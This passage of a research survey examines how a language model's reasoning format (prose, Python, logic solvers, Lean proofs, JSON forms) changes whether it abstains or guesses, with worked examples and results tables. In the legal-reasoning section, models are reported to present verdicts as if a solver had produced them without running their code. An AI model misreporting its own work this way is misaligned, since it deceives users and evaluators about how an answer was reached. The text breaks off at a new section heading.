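# How a Language Model's Reasoning Format Affects Whether It Abstains or Guesses

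## Abstaining, guessing and the formats a model can reason in

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually writes out intermediate work before it answers a hard question. This work can be ordinary prose, a Python program, a set of logical formulas or a formal proof, and its notation is called the model's reasoning format. When the model has no good answer, it can abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer, either by saying "I don't know" or by pointing out that some information is missing. It can also guess by giving a definite answer without adequate support, and this counts as a guess even if the answer turns out to be right. This report is about whether the choice of format changes how often a model abstains or guesses.

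Whether a model abstains or guesses matters because a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. A user who reads "I don't know" loses a little time and can look elsewhere, but one who is confidently given the wrong dose may act on it. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks "no answer" below any right answer, hedged or confident, and above any wrong one. Confident wrong answers rank last.

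If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and a wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average. Guessing therefore beats abstaining only when *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining.

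Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares them to school exams scored the same way. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and the paper argues that guessing persists because developers optimise for these scores.

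### Why a model might have no answer

Often the question lacks a fact that the answer depends on. In *AbstentionBench*, a test of 20 models on 20 datasets, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. They also made such questions by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. Ambiguous questions similarly leave out what the user means. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, pair "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" with a version that specifies the 2006 film. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) treats a guess in such cases as an answer to a different question, in which the model has filled in the gap itself.

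A question can also rest on a false assumption, as in "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", an example from the grading instructions reproduced in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026). Those instructions count a model as abstaining if it refuses to answer or points out the false assumption, even if it then answers a corrected version. *DeclineCraft* (2026), which tests models that look up documents before they answer, is stricter. Some of its questions concern items newer than the documents, and a model that flatly denies that such an item exists gets no credit for abstaining, because it has turned a gap in its knowledge into a claim about the world. The two rules seem compatible, since a reader needs no source to doubt winged leopards, while an item's absence from a document collection is only weak evidence that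 it doesn't exist. How models should handle such questions is still unsettled, and OpenAI revised its guidance on false or unsupported premises in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

In other cases the question is clear and someone knows the answer, but the model lacks it. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Other questions have no agreed answer, even with more detail. Kirichenko and colleagues put these in a separate category, and have further categories for events too recent for the training data and for matters of personal opinion.

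Finally, a question may contain every necessary fact but be too hard for the model. Such a question is answerable, so abstaining is right only for a model that cannot solve it. In the Model Spec's example, a competition geometry problem, a confident wrong solution and a bare statement that the question is too hard are both violations, while an honest report of failure after several attempts is a minor issue. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) examines 44 abstentions on hard problems. The model blamed time or effort in 59% of them ("This is taking too long"), admitted difficulty in 23%, described a contradiction or dead end in 14%, and cited the number of cases to check in 5%. The wording was much the same whether the model avoided an error by abstaining or gave up on a problem that models trained with lower penalties often solved, so a model's stated reason for abstaining is poor evidence that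 abstaining was wise.

Refusing a harmful request differs from abstaining for lack of knowledge, since the model may be able to answer. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) classify such refusals under "human values", separately from problems with the query and limits of the model's knowledge. These categories are less separate inside a model. Itai and colleagues used matched pairs of questions, one calling for abstention and one not, and computed the average difference in the model's internal activity between them, separately for ambiguous questions, unknown facts and harmful requests. They then added each difference to the activity of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it answered new questions. Adding the difference for one kind of abstention also changed how often the model abstained for the other kinds, which suggests that they share a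 component. Researchers who count safety refusals together with "I don't know" answers could therefore mistake general caution for the model recognizing a gap in its knowledge.

### Five formats, one problem

Ana has 5 more marbles than Ben, and together they have 17. How many does Ben have?

In free-text reasoning, also called chain of thought, the model writes something like "Take away Ana's extra 5 and 12 remain; half of 12 is 6." In program-aided reasoning it writes a program, and an interpreter runs the program to produce the answer:

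```python
total, extra = 17, 5
ben = (total - extra) // 2
print(ben)
```

In solver-aided reasoning the model only restates the problem as formulas, and a logic solver or theorem prover finds the value that satisfies them:

```
ana = ben + 5
ana + ben = 17
solve for ben
```

The program leaves the model more work than the formulas do, though both look like code. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) separates three jobs: parsing the question into a precise description, planning the steps, and executing them. In free text, the model does all three. With a program, the model still parses and plans (subtract first, then halve), and the interpreter does only the arithmetic. With a solver, the model only parses, and the solver does the rest. The solver can also report that the formulas conflict or allow several answers.

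A fourth format is a formal proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks mathematical proofs:

```lean
theorem ben_has_six (ana ben : Nat)
    (h1 : ana = ben + 5) (h2 : ana + ben = 17) : ben = 6 := by
  omega
```

The first lines state the claim, and `omega` calls a built-in procedure for whole-number arithmetic. Lean accepts the theorem only if the conclusion follows from the two hypotheses. The statement already includes the answer, 6, so the model has to commit to an answer before Lean can check anything. Lean also doesn't compare the hypotheses with the original English, so it can accept a valid proof of a mistranslated question.

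The last format is a form with named fields, which developers often require so that another program can read the reply:

```json
{"work": "17 - 5 = 12, and half of 12 is 6", "answer": 6}
```

Here the model does all the reasoning itself, as in free text, but the form restricts what it can return. If the answer field accepts only a whole number, the model has nowhere to put "I don't know". A developer can fix that by allowing an escape value, such as `null`, that means "no answer".

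The executor is whatever turns the written reasoning into an answer, which can be the model itself, an interpreter, a solver or a proof checker. Reasoning written as code isn't always run by an interpreter. *Code to Think, Think to Code* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods in which the model writes code-like text that is never run, and others in which an interpreter runs only part of the program. In Chain of Code, one of these mixed methods, the program may call undefined functions, and the model supplies their results.

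### Measuring abstention

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, of which 60 are answerable and 40 are not, with these invented results:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 45 | 10 | 5 | 60 |
| Unanswerable | – | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Coverage is the share of questions to which the model gives a definite answer. It answered 45 + 10 + 20 = 75 of the 100, so its coverage is 75%. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct, which is 45 out of 75, or 60%.

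Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. It abstained on 20 of the 40, so its recall was 50%. Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that were on unanswerable questions. This was true of 20 of its 25 abstentions, so its precision was 80%.

Kirichenko and colleagues use these definitions, but Wen and colleagues calculate recall differently. They also include wrong answers to answerable questions in the denominator, in effect treating each one as a missed chance to abstain. With the 10 such answers in this example, recall becomes 20 out of 50, or 40%. Recall figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same formula. Recall also needs to be read alongside another measure, such as coverage, to separate a model's willingness to abstain from its skill at choosing when to do so. A model that abstained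 on all 100 questions would have perfect recall but zero coverage.

When replies are in prose, another language model usually judges which ones count as abstentions. The judge in *AbstentionBench* reached 88% accuracy on a hand-labelled sample. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) applies its judge only to the final response, so a model that expresses doubt while reasoning but then commits to an answer does not count as abstaining.

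Calibration requires a confidence level for each answer, which the table lacks. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration alone does not produce abstention. A model could answer every question (100% coverage), attach 20% confidence to its worst guesses, be right on a fifth of them, and still be perfectly calibrated. For the model to abstain, someone has to choose the confidence level below which it should decline to answer.

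### Four changes at once

A researcher who replaces free text with a program appears to make one change. Usually four things change together:

1. The notation in which the model writes its work.

2. The executor. An interpreter or solver takes over steps that the model used to carry out.

3. The answers that the output allows. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) offers "undetermined" beside "yes" and "no" in its logic questions, and without that third option a model could not abstain within the rules. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) makes the effect of the options explicit. It gives models multiple-choice science questions with an abstention option, then repeats each question with the correct choice swapped for another wrong one. The question stays the same, yet abstaining goes from a mistake to the only response that scores.

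4. The way evaluators score a breakdown. A program can crash, a formula can contain a syntax error and a proof attempt can fail. Each gives a no-answer return, an output with no answer in it, and when the fault lies in the program, translation or proof attempt, and no judgement about the question stands behind it, the return is a construction failure. Ye and colleagues count solver errors as abstentions. That choice can move the results a good deal. If 6 of the 20 correct abstentions in the table were really crashes, an evaluator who excluded them would report a recall of 14 out of 40, or 35%, where another would report 50%.

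Finding that a pipeline abstains more than free text therefore doesn't show which of the four was responsible. The studies are easiest to interpret when grouped by what they varied. Some change the whole pipeline, comparing free text with a program or a solver. Others keep the model as executor and change only the notation, or leave the reasoning alone and add or remove "no answer" as a permitted response. Another group uses only free text and varies its length or the model's training, which gives a baseline for how much abstention can change when the format stays the same.

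## Why a format could change the decision: the theoretical case

Paige has 43 maths problems and 12 science problems for homework, and she finishes 44 of the 55 at school. How many maths problems does she have left?

The question has no answer, because it doesn't say how many of the 44 were maths. *When Not to Answer* (Saadat, Sogir and colleagues, 2024), a study of prompts and abstention, tested GPT-4 on a slightly different wording of it. The study paired ordinary word problems with altered copies that had no answer. Working in free text, GPT-4 added 43 and 12 to get 55, subtracted 44, and gave 11 as the number of maths problems left. The arithmetic is correct, but 11 is the number left in both subjects together. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step and still answered an unanswerable question, its answer matched the correct answer to the original version 77% of the time. The test was multiple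 choice, with options close to the original answer, so some of those matches will be luck. Even so, it looks as if the model often changed the question into one it could answer, then answered that.

A program can make the same mistake:

```python
maths, science, finished = 43, 12, 44
print(maths + science - finished)
```

It runs without error and prints 11. Every instruction is valid, so nothing stops the interpreter.

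For a solver, the model would write down only what the question states, with all quantities as whole numbers:

```
maths_done + science_done = 44
0 <= maths_done <= 43
0 <= science_done <= 12
solve for 43 - maths_done
```

Paige could have done all 12 science problems and 32 maths problems, leaving 11 maths problems, or one science problem and all 43 maths problems, leaving none. Any number in between is also possible. A solver that tests for a unique answer will flag the formulas as ambiguous, and the pipeline can then abstain.

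The interpreter and the solver both executed something that the model wrote, so execution alone can't explain why only one of them led to an abstention. A solver that looked for any solution, without testing for others, would return the first it found, perhaps 0. And Python can run the missing test if the model writes it:

```python
answers = {43 - m for m in range(44) if 0 <= 44 - m <= 12}
print(answers.pop() if len(answers) == 1 else "cannot be determined")
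```

This program tries every possible number of finished maths problems, collects the answers and prints "cannot be determined". The choice between abstaining and guessing depends on whether the executor checks that the given facts determine the answer.

The notations differ in how easily they let a model leave a fact blank. A Python variable needs a value before the program can use it, so a model that writes `43 - maths_done` must make up a value for `maths_done` or let the program crash. Evaluators would probably count the crash as a construction failure, even though the gap in the question caused it. In the solver notation of Ye and colleagues, the model can declare a variable without giving it a value.

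### What a solver's verdict reveals

Ye and colleagues define a correct answer precisely. Let Φ be the formulas, V the variables in them and Q the quantity that the question asks for. An answer *a* is correct, relative to the formulas, if

∀V (Φ ⇒ Q = *a*)

In words, Q equals *a* in every situation the formulas allow. For Paige, no number meets this condition, because the formulas allow Q to be either zero or eleven.

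One way to apply this test takes three steps:

1. The solver looks for values that make all the formulas true at once. If there are none, the formulas contradict each other and the verdict is UNSAT, short for "unsatisfiable".

2. If it finds such values, they give a candidate answer, say 0.

3. The pipeline adds the formula Q ≠ 0 and runs the solver again. If no solution remains, 0 was the only possible answer and the pipeline returns it. If there is another solution, the verdict is AMBIG, for "ambiguous".

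A pipeline that skipped the first step would accept every number when the formulas are contradictory, because anything follows from a contradiction. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to work with the solver Z3, includes the same safeguard for yes-or-no claims. It counts a claim as proved only if the facts are consistent and adding the claim's negation makes them inconsistent.

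The solver can also fail to reach a verdict. The formulas may contain a syntax error, time may run out, or Z3 may return "unknown". "Unknown" means that Z3 could not determine whether the formulas have a solution, which can happen even when the question has a definite answer.

All these verdicts concern formulas that a language model wrote. Most of the failures that Ye and colleagues print come from answerable questions that the model mistranslated. In one, a dog is 30 inches long, its tail is half as long as its body, and its head is a sixth as long as its body, so the tail is 9 inches. The model wrote that the tail was half the dog's full length, that the head was a sixth of it, and that the two together made up all of it. A 15-inch tail and a 5-inch head don't add up to 30 inches, so the verdict was UNSAT.

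Another question asks for the third of three numbers that sum to 500, where the first is 200 and the second is twice the third. The answer is 100, but the model left out the total of 500, so the verdict was AMBIG. On puzzles about family relations, however, Ye and colleagues found that AMBIG usually arose where the story itself was unclear, for instance about whose son "his son" was.

Abstaining after a mistranslation is still useful, since bad formulas rarely give good answers, and the answers this solver pipeline gave were right more often than those of a program pipeline. But it would often be false to tell the user that the question was ambiguous.

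A unique answer doesn't prove that the translation was correct, either. In one question, Martin rings a small bell "4 times more than 1/3 as often" as a big bell, and rings the two 52 times in total. Here "4 times more" means four rings more than a third of the big bell's count, so the big bell rings 36 times. The model multiplied by four instead, and its formulas have one solution, in which the big bell rings about 22.3 times. If the model had also required whole numbers of rings, the solver would have found a contradiction.

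Solver errors mostly reflect how well the model writes formulas. In Ganguly and colleagues' tests, 41.3% of the solver calls made by a model with 4 billion parameters ended in an error. After further training, the error rate on the same problems was 19.0%, although the questions were no clearer. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes these errors from mistranslations that run without an error by reporting separately how often formulas run and how often those that run give the right answer.

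Which verdicts a user can trust depends on whether the mistranslation drops or adds information. If the formulas omit something in the question, as when the model dropped the 500, they may allow answers that the question rules out. AMBIG is then unreliable, but a unique answer can be trusted because it follows from information that is also in the question. If the formulas instead add information, AMBIG can be trusted because extra information can't create new possibilities, but a unique answer may depend on what the model added.

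*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) proposes a way to certify one direction of implication at a time. A formula is "necessary" if the original statement implies it, and "sufficient" if it implies the original statement. A solver works out which candidate formulas imply which others. For statements in ordinary language, though, a language model still judges how the candidates relate to the original, so the certificate depends on those judgements being correct.

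For abstention, adding information is the more dangerous mistake, because it can make an unanswerable question appear answerable. If the model adds `science_done = 12` to Paige's formulas, the solver finds exactly one answer, 11. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in a study of legal reasoning that is also called *Know Your Limits*, found that models make this mistake, adding assumptions about harm and surviving obligations that the source text didn't support.

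Even with a perfect translation, finding several solutions doesn't always mean the model should abstain. *BeyondBench* (2025), a test built from generated reasoning problems, counts the solutions to each problem and accepts any of them. That suits a puzzle that asks for any valid arrangement, but it would be wrong for Paige's homework, which had one true state that the question didn't give enough information to determine.

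### Evidence for and evidence against

When the question is whether a claim is true, an evaluator can ask a model to choose between "true" and "false", or can ask for the evidence on each side separately. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, do the second, which they call bilateral evaluation. One prompt asks whether the model can verify the claim, and another asks whether it can refute it. The four combinations lead to three responses:

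| Can verify? | Can refute? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| No | No | Abstain: a gap |
| Yes | Yes | Abstain: a conflict |

The worked example uses the claim that America was discovered in 1492. The model could neither verify nor refute it because people disagree about who discovered America, so the result was a gap.

The approach draws on older ideas in logic. Stephen Kleene used a third truth value for missing information. In 1977 Nuel Belnap described a computer reasoning from incomplete and contradictory information. The philosopher Ian Rumfitt argued in 2000 that understanding a statement means knowing when to deny it as well as when to assert it. Allen and colleagues keep Kleene's third value for replies with no usable verdict, such as those lost to a timeout, so that these aren't counted as a considered "I can't tell", though they didn't need it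 in any of 14,400 evaluations.

A solver can draw the same distinctions. If the formulas prove neither a claim nor its negation, there is a gap, the yes-or-no counterpart of AMBIG. If they prove both, they contradict each other and the verdict is UNSAT. In ordinary logic a contradiction proves everything, so an ordinary solver can then conclude nothing useful about any other claim. Allen and colleagues use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not prove everything. They applied it to a medication-safety knowledge base with 228 stated and 712 inferred statements and found 92 conflicts, including one involving an inference that opioids are non-addictive. The rest of the knowledge base remained usable, so a system could abstain on the affected claims alone.

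They also tested bilateral evaluation on factual questions with six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Macro F1, a standard accuracy score, was about 6 points higher on the claims the models judged than when they had to call every claim true or false. However, the models judged only about 54% of the claims. Because the comparison method had to answer everything, the result doesn't show that asking two questions works better than asking one with a confidence threshold.

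Conflicts made up about 30% of the results and gaps between 11% and 20%, but the balance varied a lot by model. In a breakdown by topic, GPT models produced conflicts 59.0% of the time and almost no gaps, while Claude models produced conflicts 19.6% of the time and gaps 30.4%. A rule to abstain only when evidence was missing would almost never have led the GPT models to abstain.

The models did all this in ordinary language, without a solver, so a prompt can also supply a check for missing or conflicting support. This check is weaker than a solver's because the model itself judges whether it can verify or refute the claim.

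*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) shows how a pipeline can blur these distinctions again. Gabriel and Wang translate reasoning problems into Narsese, a formal language for an engine designed to work with incomplete knowledge, and label each claim True, False or Uncertain. In one problem, Jasiah values creativity and loves drawings, and anyone who does both is artistic. The claim to be labeled is that Jasiah is not innovative. No fact or rule mentions innovation, so the right label is Uncertain.

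Their engine reports a frequency, the share of the evidence that supports the claim. The pipeline turns 0.50 or more into True, 0.05 or less into False, and anything in between into Uncertain. Evenly split evidence therefore counts as True, where bilateral evaluation would report a conflict. The pipeline also records Uncertain if the engine returns nothing, and it runs the engine for only 20 inference cycles before giving it the question. So Uncertain can mean weak support, no relevant facts or too little computation. Gabriel and Wang acknowledge that other thresholds or cycle limits could change how often Uncertain appears.

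### Does free text favour guessing?

The simplest reason a format could change the decision is that no step in free text can block an answer. A model can write a flawed argument, or reach a dead end, and still finish with "the answer is 11". *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that language models generally don't enforce the logical validity of their output. By contrast, a developer can set up a solver pipeline to print an answer only if there is a unique solution.

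That protection disappears if the model chooses the final answer. In *Sequent-Prover*, Z3's output goes back to the model, which can revise its formulas and run them again. The model decides when it has enough feedback, then submits a final answer in a separate step. In the study of legal reasoning, models did not even run their code. They reasoned informally and reported "Entailment" or "Contradiction" as though a solver had produced the verdict. When the researchers ran the code, the result was "Neutral".

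Another reason, given in *LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022), is that "unknown" has no natural chain of thought. If a claim follows from the facts, a model can write out the proof step by step. To justify "unknown", it would have to show that neither the claim nor its negation can be proved, and no single line of deduction can show that. A model that reasons forward from the facts also has trouble telling when to stop, because there may always be another inference to try.

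Kazemi and colleagues' system works backward from the claim. To decide whether Fred is round, it first looks for a fact that settles the matter. If there is none, it looks for rules that conclude something is round and tries to prove each rule's conditions in the same way. When no rule is left to try, it returns UNKNOWN, without needing a separate argument for that answer. It also returns UNKNOWN when a claim's proof is longer than the search's fixed depth limit. Kazemi and colleagues found that free-text reasoning trailed this method by more when the test included unknown claims.

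But a short chain of thought can often justify "unknown". Paige's problem needs only this: "If she finished all 12 science problems, 11 maths problems are left. If she finished only one science problem, none are left. Both fit, so the question doesn't settle it." Two such examples are enough, and the solver reaches AMBIG by finding two. For Jasiah, it's enough to check that neither "he is innovative" nor "he is not innovative" contradicts a stated fact. Finding such a pair can be hard when many rules interact, but in a school word problem it takes a couple of sentences.

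The difficulty that Kazemi and colleagues describe may therefore come more from the examples that models learn from than from logic. Their free-text prompts used the proof of each claim as its explanation, but an unknown claim has no proof. Textbook solutions have the same bias, since they nearly always end in an answer.

Prose also has an advantage over code. A model can write "the question doesn't say how many of these were maths" at any point, without special syntax, and a reader will understand it. Code can hide the same gap in a default value:

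```python
def maths_left(science_done=12):
    return 43 - (44 - science_done)
```

Calling `maths_left()` returns 11. The default of 12 assumes that Paige finished all her science, but nothing marks it as an assumption, and a user who sees only the output won't know about it. If the reasoning were in prose, a reader could at least see the words "assuming she finished all her science" and question them.

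This is a good reason to think that prose allows doubt, but it gives little reason to expect models to express it. How often they do depends partly on what their training rewards. In Saadat and colleagues' study, asking GPT models to reason step by step had mixed effects. GPT-4's explanation of the Paige problem never mentioned an assumption about science. Another item in the study's set gives the distances jumped by a grasshopper (31 inches) and a frog (35 inches) but includes no question. GPT-4 added the distances and answered 66.

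A solver wouldn't necessarily have helped there, because its input needs a line stating what to solve for, and the model could have invented that line as easily as it invented the sum. In another item, Jerry adds 2 action figures to a shelf, removes 7 and ends up with 10, and the question asks how many *anime* figures he had at the start. The solver will report AMBIG if the model gives anime figures their own variable, but it will return 15 if the model treats them as the action figures, as GPT-4 did in prose.

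## Experiments that compare free text with programs and solvers

A pipeline that abstains more often is an improvement only if most of the answers it withholds would have been wrong. Several research groups have tested this by giving the same questions to different pipelines and counting the outcomes. The first experiments, from 2022 and 2023, used models that are now far out of date, so their exact numbers matter less than whether newer models show the same pattern.

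### Fewer answers, more of them right

Ye and colleagues compared a program pipeline with a solver pipeline on code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for writing code. They used three sets of questions. GSM is a collection of school maths word problems, and GSM-SYS contains the GSM problems whose written solutions use simultaneous equations. CLUTRR consists of short stories from which the model has to work out how two people are related. Nearly all of these questions have answers, so the most an abstention could do was avoid a mistake. All figures are percentages:

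| | Correct | Wrong | Error or timeout | UNSAT | AMBIG | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-SYS, program | 43.3 | 52.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 95.8 | 45.2 |
| GSM-SYS, solver | 69.4 | 20.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 90.0 | 77.1 |
| GSM, program | 72.7 | 25.7 | 1.6 | – | – | 98.4 | 73.8 |
| GSM, solver | 71.8 | 21.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 93.0 | 77.2 |
| CLUTRR, program | 58.9 | 21.0 | 20.1 | – | – | 79.9 | 73.7 |
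| CLUTRR, solver | 68.3 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 15.5 | 5.0 | 76.0 | 89.9 |

On GSM-SYS, selective accuracy rises from 45.2% with the program pipeline to 77.1% with the solver pipeline, mostly because the solver pipeline answers more questions correctly. It gave 31.9 points fewer wrong answers, with 26.1 points more correct answers and 5.8 points more abstentions. Solvers are good at simultaneous equations, which the model often rearranged wrongly when it had to write a program.

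GSM shows the effect of abstaining more clearly because the two pipelines got almost the same number of questions right. The solver pipeline abstained 5.4 points more often, and its rates of wrong and correct answers were 4.5 and 0.9 points lower, respectively. With *c* as the penalty for a wrong answer, as before, the solver pipeline scores higher whenever *c* is above 0.2, meaning that the penalty is more than a fifth of the credit for a correct answer.

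On CLUTRR, the program pipeline returned no answer almost as often as the solver pipeline (20.1% of the time against 24.0%). The program's failures were all errors, while most of the solver's were contradictions between formulas. A crash shows only that the code was broken, but a contradiction can also reveal that the model misread the story, even when its formulas run without error. This may be part of why the solver's remaining answers were much more reliable.

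Whether returning no answer counts for or against a pipeline depends on the scoring method. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (2025) compares free text with solver pipelines on general-knowledge questions, such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock, and defines "error rate" as the share of questions with no answer. By that measure, the solver's 24% on CLUTRR would count against it.

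Ye and colleagues also tried up to 40 attempts per question, taking the most common answer. Accuracy on GSM rose to 84.8% for the solver and 82.4% for the program, so the solver moved from slightly behind to slightly ahead. They attribute this to coverage, since with more attempts the solver pipeline more often finds an answer to return. A faithful translation of an ambiguous question will be ambiguous every time, so an abstention that disappears on the next attempt was probably caused by a bad translation.

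### Caution that comes from lost information

Unlike the maths experiments, *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) included questions where abstaining was the right answer. Models translated a set of premises and a conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some". A theorem prover called Prover9 then returned True if the conclusion followed, False if its negation followed, and Uncertain if neither did. *LINC* compared this method with free text, using GPT-4 on 182 questions from FOLIO, a set of logic puzzles written by experts. Both methods took a majority vote over ten attempts.

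In free text, GPT-4 answered True to 32% of the questions, False to 27% and Uncertain to 41%. The prover pipeline returned True for 24%, False for 17% and Uncertain for 57%, with errors on the remaining 2%. When the pipeline answered True or False, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for free text. But it correctly answered only 60% of the questions whose correct answer was True or False, compared with 75% for free text.

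Together with the overall accuracies, these rates are enough to work out roughly what happened to every 100 questions:

| | Free text | Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Correct True or False | 48 | 38 |
| Wrong True or False | 11 | 3 |
| Correct Uncertain | 27 | 34 |
| Uncertain, but there was an answer | 14 | 23 |
| Error | 0 | 2 |

Abstention recall was therefore about 94% with the prover and 76% in free text, while abstention precision was about 60% with the prover and 67% in free text. The prover pipeline rarely guessed, but about four in ten of its abstentions were on questions that had an answer. Overall accuracy was 72.5% with the prover and 75.3% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

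Olausson and colleagues trace the extra caution to the translation. In one puzzle, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read the book *Walden*. GPT-4 translated both sentences but left out that Harry is a person and that *Walden* is a book, so the prover couldn't conclude that Harry gained knowledge. In another, GPT-3.5 wrote that squares have the property `FourSides` and that anything with the property `FourSided` is a shape. The prover treated the two names as unrelated symbols, so it returned Uncertain when asked if squares are shapes.

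The translations often dropped information but rarely added any. When information is only lost, a definite verdict can be trusted but an Uncertain one can't, which explains both the 93% and the surplus of Uncertain verdicts. Results on ProofWriter, the researchers' other test set, support this explanation. Its puzzles are machine-made, with sentences like "All quiet people are round", so translation loses little information. GPT-4 with the prover reached 98.3% accuracy there, 26 points above free text. If the prover itself caused the extra abstentions, they would have appeared on ProofWriter too.

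Free text had a different problem. GPT-4 sometimes expressed doubt and then ignored it. Given premises about mammals and teeth, it wrote that there was no evidence that platypuses are reptiles, then concluded that the statement was false. It did the same with the claim that space is a vampire. Both answers count as guesses under the puzzle's rules, because the premises don't rule out either claim. But both claims are false in reality, so some of the answers scored as overconfident reflect ordinary knowledge that the model was supposed to ignore.

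### The same trade on newer models

In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025) ran the LINC pipeline on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On 204 FOLIO questions, free text was more accurate than the prover with all five models, by between 3 points (Mistral 7B) and 20 points (Gemma 3 12B). They broke down the labels for one model, Qwen2.5 7B, and found too few Uncertain answers in free text and too many from the prover, as in the 2023 results. The prover's extra Uncertain answers again came from mismatched symbols. For example, if one premise uses `Dog` and another uses `CuteDog`, the prover can't connect them without a premise stating that a cute dog is a dog.

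Their main experiment used 81 FOLIO questions in which other researchers had replaced the nouns with implausible ones without changing the logic. When the models answered without written reasoning, accuracy fell by between 11 and 41 points. About a fifth of Qwen2.5 7B's answers flipped from True to False, so the unfamiliar nouns led it to give definite wrong answers rather than express uncertainty. Free-text reasoning helped, but Mistral still lost 26 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 20. With the prover, no model's accuracy changed by more than 5 points, and the mix of labels for Qwen2.5 7B hardly changed.

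This is decent evidence that a prover protects against being misled by familiar wording. It's weaker evidence for using one, since free text was more accurate than the prover with every model, even on the altered questions. Bansal and colleagues narrowed the gap by having the model explain each premise in prose before translating it. On the full FOLIO set, this was more accurate than plain translation with all five models, but still less accurate than free text.

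They also tried returning Prover9's error messages to the model so that it could fix its formulas. More formulas ran, but accuracy fell, because the repaired formulas more often had the wrong meaning. This preliminary test suggests that some construction failures had stopped bad translations from becoming wrong answers.

Contracts give a harder test than puzzles. In the study of legal reasoning described earlier, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues asked whether clauses from real non-disclosure agreements entail a statement, contradict it, or are neutral, meaning that they don't settle it. They compared a plain prompt, in which the model simply picks a label, with a pipeline in which the solver Z3 decides. The table gives the two most common kinds of error as percentages of all questions, along with accuracy:

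| Model | Neutral called entailed: plain | Neutral called entailed: solver | Entailed called neutral: plain | Entailed called neutral: solver | Accuracy: plain | Accuracy: solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 63.1 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 | 68.4 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 18.1 | 66.0 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25.9 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 14.9 | 65.1 | 48.3 |
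| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 55.9 | 42.1 |

With all five models, the solver pipeline made fewer unsupported claims of entailment but missed more real entailments. Only Claude was more accurate overall with the solver. How many real entailments the pipeline misses seems to depend heavily on how well the model translates the text for the solver.

The solver's correct verdicts and listed errors also don't account for between about 6% and 23% of the questions. Faulty Z3 code, which the study reports as a recurring failure, probably explains much of this gap, though the published rates don't add up exactly in some other conditions either.

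As a control, the researchers gave the models the formal pipeline's detailed instructions but asked for a label straight away. Every model made more unsupported claims of entailment, so the instructions alone can't explain why the solver pipeline made fewer.

The answer key is a more serious worry. The researchers relabelled the data using a solver's strict definition of "entailed", which moved 71 examples from entailed to neutral. In one of them, a contract covers all information, however it is "disclosed or recorded", and the question is whether confidential information may include things said aloud. The new label is neutral because nothing states that speaking is a form of disclosure. Many lawyers would call that entailed and find the solver's answer pedantic. Even the study's two annotators, using the strict definition, agreed on only 81% of the labels. How often a model is counted as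 guessing depends partly on which unstated assumptions the evaluator allows.

The most recent replication, *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, November 2026), tested free text, LINC and several other solver pipelines on five newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3. Averaged over the models, LINC scored 78.0% on FOLIO, against 80.9% for free text, and 96.4% on ProofWriter, against 87.0%. As in 2023, the prover had a clear advantage on ProofWriter's simple artificial sentences and none on FOLIO's natural ones. Even on ProofWriter, some models now gain little from the prover. GPT-5 Nano scored 96.0% in free text and 97.3% with LINC.

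### When free text abstains too much

In most of these comparisons, free text erred towards guessing. Two experiments found the opposite.

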